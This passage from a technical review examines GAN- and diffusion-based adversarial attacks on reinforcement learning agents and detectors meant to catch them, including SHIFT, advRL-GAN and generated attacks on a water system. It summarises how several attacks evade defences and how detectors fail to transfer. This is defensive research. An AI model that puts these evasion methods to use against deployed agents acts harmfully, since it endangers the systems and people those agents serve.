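That would be three hours of recording if every frame counted as independent, but 297 hours, or more than 12 days, if we used the effective sample size for ρ = 0.98. The second figure is probably too high, because extreme scores tend to be less strongly correlated than ordinary scores. Three hours without a false alarm are enough if separate false alarms occur independently and at a constant rate. But a three-hour recording from one corridor on one afternoon is weak evidence about the false-alarm rate at night.

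The rule for choosing the threshold also matters. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) describes a detector for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data. The detector's threshold is the 99th percentile of the normal scores, so by design it produces about 1% false alarms, which is far too many at 60 decisions a second. With only 100 independent samples, the 99th percentile depends on the one or two highest scores.

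For the detector PEDM, the July 2026 benchmark by Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score among held-out normal samples. With n independent samples, the probability that the next normal sample exceeds this threshold is 1/(n + 1), or about 0.33% for n = 300. Collecting more data lowers the false-alarm rate, but a single unusual normal frame among the added samples is enough to raise the threshold, so the detector may miss more attacks.

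A defender could instead fit a curve to the highest scores and extrapolate to one in 216,000. This requires less data, but the answer depends on the shape assumed for the curve where there are no observations.

### What each side has to collect

An attacker needs to interact with the victim, or to have a simulator accurate enough that attacks developed in it also work on the victim. This can take a lot of data. Tretschk and colleagues trained each of their generators for more than 40 million frames, and He and colleagues used 40,000 recorded episodes. But the attacker can produce these data at will, and can tell directly from the victim's return whether an attack is working. The attacker may also need only one reliable way to make the agent fail.

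Some attacks need very little data. Tekgul and colleagues computed their universal perturbation from a single recorded episode, but they had a copy of the victim's network. Such access can replace a lot of interaction with the victim, and an attacker with little data might do better without a GAN.

The defender has to record every condition in which the agent is supposed to work, including different lighting, weather, levels and degrees of wear. Rare conditions are the hardest to record. If a normal condition occurs in one episode in 20, there is a 21% chance that none of 30 episodes will include it. For a condition that occurs in one episode in 1,000, the defender needs about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of recording it at least once.

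The defender also gets less feedback. If the recordings leave out a condition, tests on those same recordings won't reveal the gap, and the defender learns of it only later, when the detector raises false alarms. Real attacks on deployed agents are scarce too, so the defender has few examples for measuring how many the detector would miss. The defender can generate test attacks with known methods, but future attackers may use others.

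### Pretraining, simulation and simpler detectors

Pretraining starts from a GAN already trained on a larger dataset. Karras and colleagues tried this with 1,336 faces from works of art, starting from a GAN trained on photographs of faces. They measured the results with the kernel inception distance, which is similar to the FID but less distorted by small datasets. The distance, multiplied by 1,000, fell from 35.66 to 3.16 with pretraining alone, to 2.41 with ADA alone and to 0.81 with both. On images of breast tissue, however, ADA did slightly better without pretraining. The variety of the earlier data seemed to matter more than its similarity to the new data.

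Pretraining could both help and harm a detector. A generator that has seen many other games may be able to rebuild abnormal screens as well as normal ones, and a detector that relies on reconstruction errors would then fail to tell them apart. Pretraining seems safer for an attacker, who only needs the altered screens to mislead the victim.

Simulation can provide far more variety than real recordings. A driving simulator can produce fog, night and heavy traffic on demand, using its developers' knowledge of how these conditions look. But a detector trained only on simulated images may treat ordinary camera noise as abnormal, so real recordings are still needed to set its threshold. Attacks have the same problem. For example, BBGAN's camera and lighting settings failed to transfer from a simple model of a car to a detailed one.

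Simpler detectors have fewer quantities to estimate. In the miniature Breakout from the November study by Mittag and colleagues, each observation has about 1,600 binary pixels, so a full covariance matrix has about 1.28 million distinct entries, too many to estimate from the available clean episodes. Mittag and colleagues used a fixed random projection to reduce each observation to 128 numbers, which leaves 8,256 entries. The projection requires no training data, but it may lose details that would reveal an attack.

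*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only two statistics: an average over the episode and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. The detector matched or outperformed more complex ones on standard reinforcement learning tests, with an average accuracy gain of about 5 percentage points and about 600 times less computation. A simple detector is therefore the sensible starting point when recordings are scarce, although these results don't prove that it needs less data. It could still miss small perturbations that barely change episode averages.

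### Why generated samples cannot fill the gaps

It is tempting to train a GAN on the few available recordings and use it to generate more. But the generator knows about the agent's environment only through those recordings. In information theory, the data processing inequality expresses this limit:

I(C; S) ≤ I(C; X)

Here C is the true range of normal conditions, X is the recordings, S is the samples from a GAN trained only on X, and I is the amount of information one variable contains about another. The GAN's samples cannot contain more information about the normal conditions than the recordings do, however many it produces.

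If a robot's recordings show a corridor only by day, a GAN trained on them can generate thousands more daytime images. It might also generate dark ones, but nothing in the data determines whether they look like the real corridor at night. That information has to come from new recordings, a simulator, pretraining data or prior knowledge. For example, a defender who knows that a game treats left and right alike can add mirrored screens as valid training examples.

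Generated samples can still help a model make better use of the data it has. Pan and colleagues used their GAN to produce more images of the three-cell stage of embryo development, which is brief and therefore rare in recordings. With these images added to its training data, a classifier recognised 69% of three-cell images, up from 6%. The original data already included this stage, and the generated images gave it more weight.

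Such large gains seem unusual in anomaly detection. *Applications of Generative Adversarial Networks in Anomaly Detection* found that studies using GANs to add artificial anomalies reported only minor improvements. Of the 128 papers it reviewed, only 21% evaluated the quality of the generated data.

Generated samples are particularly unsuitable for setting a detector's threshold. A defender could train a GAN on 100 normal screens, generate 648,000 more and find that the detector flags none of them. This would show that the detector very rarely flags the GAN's output, but it could still flag several percent of real normal screens.

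## Do detectors trained on generated attacks recognise other attacks?

A defender could combine the two uses of GANs by generating attacks and training a detector on them. The detector would be an ordinary classifier that learns to separate clean observations from attacked ones, whereas most detectors described so far learn only from normal data.

The main argument for this approach is that real attacks are rare. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a survey of detectors for attacks on computer networks, cites a shortage of attack samples as a reason to generate more with GANs. A GAN trained only on a few recorded attacks cannot add information about other attacks. But a generator like advRL-GAN's learns by trying perturbations on the victim policy, so it may find attacks that nobody has recorded.

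The main objection is that the detector may learn to recognise the traces of one generator. For example, if advRL-GAN's redrawing blurs the ball in Pong, a detector trained on its screens could do very well by looking only for the blur. It would then miss an attack that adds a perturbation to the original screen. A tester could check for this by passing clean screens through advRL-GAN with the perturbation set to zero. If the detector flags these harmless screens, it has learned to recognise the redrawing. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that defences for reinforcement learning agents are mostly tailored to particular attacks and often fail against new or modified ones.

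### Generated attacks on a water system

Zheng, Sayghe and Anubi (2021), in *Algorithm Design for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems using an Automated Attack Generative Model*, used physics to make up for the lack of recorded attacks. They simulated a water supply with ten controlled tanks and 40 sensor readings, some of which an attacker falsifies. Their generator is modelled on a GAN's, but two fixed formulas derived from the system's equations take the place of a trained discriminator. For a set of false readings e, ‖M₁e‖ measures the disturbance to the total water level, and ‖M₂e‖ measures the mismatch that the system's existing alarm checks. The generator minimises

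J(e) = max(0, α − ‖M₁e‖) + max(0, ‖M₂e‖ − ε)

The loss is zero once the disturbance is at least α and the mismatch is at most ε. With Zheng and colleagues' values of α = 0.2 and ε = 0.6, an attack with a disturbance of 0.15 and a mismatch of 0.7 has a loss of 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. The loss doesn't reward variety, so a generator that always produced the same successful attack would have zero loss. Zheng and colleagues got some variety by randomly choosing which sensors to attack.

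The detector is a small neural network that marks each sensor as safe or attacked. One version was trained on random false signals, and another on random false signals plus generated attacks. Of the sensors marked safe, 73.87% really were safe with the first version and 83.31% with the second.

The lower figure may be no better than guessing. In a later simulation, the attacks covered between 2 and 20 of the 40 sensors. If the attacks in this test were spread evenly over the same range, a detector that marked every sensor safe would score 72.5%. In that case, the detector would have learned almost nothing about these attacks from random signals and nearly everything from the generated ones.

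In the later simulation, the system estimated the water levels without using the sensors marked as attacked. It stayed close to normal operation more often with the detector that had trained on generated attacks. But the test attacks came from the same generator, so the result does not show how the detector would handle attacks from a different one. A fixed formula controlled the water, so the experiment also did not show whether the detector can protect a reinforcement learning policy.

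### Reinforcement learning as the attacker

In *Deep reinforcement learning based Evasion Generative Adversarial Network for botnet detection* (2023), Randhawa, Aslam and colleagues at Northumbria, Hull and other universities used a reinforcement learning agent to strengthen a GAN's discriminator. They wanted to detect traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Botnet traffic made up only about 0.65% to 2.7% of each of their three datasets. One contained 1,748 botnet records among 248,677.

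RELEVAGAN is a GAN that generates extra botnet records, and its discriminator also serves as the botnet detector. In each training round, a reinforcement learning agent alters features of real botnet records, such as the number of packets per second. The agent earns a reward when the discriminator classifies an altered record as normal, and the discriminator then trains on those misclassified records.

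The GAN's training settled at least 20 rounds earlier with the agent than without it on all three datasets. However, the full 150 rounds took longer because the agent adds computing time.

The agent found no more successful alterations after the eighth round. This could mean that the discriminator had become robust, or that the agent was too weak. The agent could change a feature only by that feature's smallest value in the dataset. If that value was zero, as it easily could be for a count of bytes, the agent could not change the feature.

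Randhawa and colleagues did not test the finished detector on attacks from any other method. They acknowledge that mode collapse may have occurred, but set the possibility aside because detection had improved. The only reinforcement learning policy in the study is the attacker's, so the experiment does not show how to protect a policy.

*Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026) used a GAN and the fast gradient sign method to disguise malicious network traffic, then trained a detector on the disguised traffic. This training raised the detection rate from 77.8% to 93.0% on one dataset and from 86.2% to almost 100% on the other, although the paper's conclusion suggests that these rates are for undisguised attacks. The trained detector caught 87.6% of the GAN's attacks on the first dataset and 91.2% on the second.

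Soltani and colleagues describe testing a detector trained on one method's attacks against the other method's attacks, but they don't report those results separately. The detection rates also leave out false alarms, which the F1 score counts along with missed attacks. On the second dataset, a simple nearest-neighbour classifier that had never seen a generated attack had an F1 score of 82.0 against the GAN's attacks, compared with 79.8 for the trained detector.

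### Transfer between attacks on image classifiers

Research on image classifiers provides better evidence on transfer, because several studies trained a detector on one attack and tested it on others. Their results ranged from nearly perfect to no better than chance.

Detectors transfer most easily to attacks similar to those they were trained on. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained on the fast gradient sign method averaged 99.8% accuracy on other gradient attacks. Against TIPIM, a different kind of attack, its F1 score, averaged over clean and altered images, fell to 84.4%.

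The detector's design also matters. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) compared detectors trained on a single simple gradient attack. One recognised only variants of that attack, while another caught more than 90% of the successful attacks in most tests, with a false-alarm rate below 10%.

Two detectors trained on the same attack can have different weaknesses. *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* (2022) trained its detector on Carlini–Wagner attacks and compared it with an older detector trained on the same attacks. The new detector was 94% accurate on JSMA, which makes large changes to a few pixels, but only 55% accurate on the fast gradient sign method. The older detector was 70% accurate on JSMA and 97% accurate on the fast gradient sign method.

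An average over several attacks can hide a detector's failure on one of them. In *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023), a detector trained on one attack had an average AUC above 0.98 on unfamiliar attacks in two image datasets. But when the researchers trained it on a different attack and tested it on AutoAttack, a strong combination of attack methods, its performance fell below 50%. The worst result matters more than the average because an attacker who can choose the method will choose one the detector misses.

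### SHIFT, an attack that changes what the agent sees

Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on game screens with their diffusion attack, SHIFT. They trained a detector to distinguish real screens from those generated by an ordinary diffusion model. The detector flagged 97.6% of the ordinary model's screens in Pong and 95.5% in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. It flagged only 3–5% of SHIFT's screens, although a diffusion model generates those too.

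This supports the objection that a detector may learn one generator's traces. The ordinary generated screens were harmless, however, so this does not quite test training on generated attacks. A detector trained on SHIFT's own screens might recognise them, but Sun and colleagues do not report trying this.

SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O, which erased the pedestrians in the driving simulator, changes details of the true scene, while SHIFT-I shows the agent an imaginary but consistent sequence of events. Both assume the attacker knows the policy and its defences and can see the true state at every step.

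Sun and colleagues tested SHIFT against five defences. Three of them, including Zhang and colleagues' penalty, change how the agent is trained. The other two, DP-DQN and DMBP, use diffusion models to recover the true screen from the altered one. The table gives average returns when SHIFT could attack at every step.

| Task | No attack | No defence, SHIFT-O | DMBP, SHIFT-O | DMBP, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
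| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −14.0 | −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354.0 | −184.8 | −302.0 |
| Driving simulator | 40.3 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

In a separate test, a PPO agent defended by DMBP scored 20.8 in Pong under a gradient attack with a budget of 1/255, but −20.0 under SHIFT-I. A defender who had tested only the gradient attack would have judged the agent almost perfectly safe.

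In Freeway, several defended agents lost only about 35–45% of their return, less than the loss of more than 50% that the paper describes. SHIFT-O did much less harm when it could attack only a quarter of the steps. With DMBP, the agent then scored 31.0 in Freeway and 65.4 in Doom. SHIFT-I remained strong under the same limit, but it had an advantage in this comparison because it kept showing the agent imaginary scenes between attacks.

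Sun and colleagues describe a "trilemma" for attackers. An attack should change the meaning of the scene, fit what the agent saw before and stay close to the true scene, but existing methods achieve at most two of these. Small pixel perturbations do not change the meaning. SHIFT-O can make an object disappear abruptly, which does not fit the earlier frames. SHIFT-I moves away from the true scene, so a single reliable observation of the real state, perhaps from a second, independent sensor, could expose it.

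SHIFT is also slow, taking about 0.2 seconds to alter each screen, compared with 0.02 seconds for the gradient attacks.

### A detector that trains without attacks

A detector trained only on normal behaviour cannot overfit to one generator's attacks, since every attack is new to it. In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues built such a detector for a simulated self-driving car, whose driving policy they trained with PPO. The policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing.

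The detector examines the activity inside the policy's neural network instead of the observation. Pintor and colleagues fitted 11 standard outlier detectors to 500 normal samples, taking one step from each episode to avoid nearly identical samples. They tested the detectors on 1,000 new normal samples and 1,000 samples from each of three attacks, which made the car brake, accelerate or keep changing lanes.

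Eight of the 11 detectors reached an AUC of 1.00 on all three attacks, and the weakest reached 0.90. The three attacks have different goals but use the same gradient method, so the test covers little variety. The AUCs are also for the largest perturbation, which has a Euclidean norm of 3. If the car observed five vehicles, with four numbers for each, a norm of 3 would allow every number to change by about 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a large change should be easy to detect.

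Pintor and colleagues also report that the detector prevented crashes, but they set its false-alarm rate at 10% and stopped the drive at the first alarm. If false alarms were independent across steps, only about 1.5% of normal 40-step drives would finish without an alarm. A car that nearly always stops early will crash less often whether or not the detector recognises attacks. The paper does not report how the detector affects normal driving or test an attacker who knows about the detector.

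### What a fair test would require

A fair test has to keep whole kinds of attack out of training. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which presents a detector for image classifiers, notes that training a detector on a mixture of attacks and then testing it on each of them does not test it on unseen attacks. For a stricter test, the paper trains its detector on white-box attacks and tests it on black-box ones, then does the reverse.

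A defender who trains a detector on Pong screens altered by advRL-GAN could test it on increasingly different attacks. The easiest test would use a second advRL-GAN trained from a different random start. If the detector fails this test, it has learned only the traces of a single network. A harder test would use another learned attack, such as SEBA, and the hardest would use attacks that work differently, such as universal perturbations and SHIFT. Running the same tests on a detector trained only on clean screens would show whether training on generated attacks helped.

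Detectors should also be tested against an attacker who knows about the detector and optimises against it. Such an attacker, with no limit on the perturbation, defeated Wang and colleagues' class-conditional GAN. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, report that their detector for Atari agents remained effective against attacks designed to get past it. It examines how the policy's loss curves around an observation, so it does not depend on how an attack was made.

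Studies should report the agent's return alongside detection rates, measured with and without the detector, both under attack and in normal operation. A detector that catches 95% of altered Pong frames may still miss the few that decide a point. It may also lower the return by interrupting normal play.

Xiong and colleagues came closest to meeting all of these requirements, though without a GAN. They measured returns, tested informed attackers, and trained the denoiser on only two of their four attacks. The detector missed fewer than 4% of attacked observations, and the defence was no weaker against the two held-out attacks. The most harmful attack was one of the training attacks for six of the ten policies and one of the held-out attacks for the other four.

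No study appears to have run a GAN attack and a GAN detector against the same reinforcement learning policy. Sedlmeier and colleagues tested GAN detectors on unfamiliar game levels, but without an attack. The two detectors that He and colleagues tested on advRL-GAN's screens were apparently not GANs. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022) attacked a drone's policy and built two detectors for it, but neither was a GAN. One was a convolutional network, which reached 80% accuracy, and the other was an LSTM. Sun and colleagues did not compare SHIFT with advRL-GAN, and argue that GAN attacks on image classifiers would need substantial changes to work on agents.
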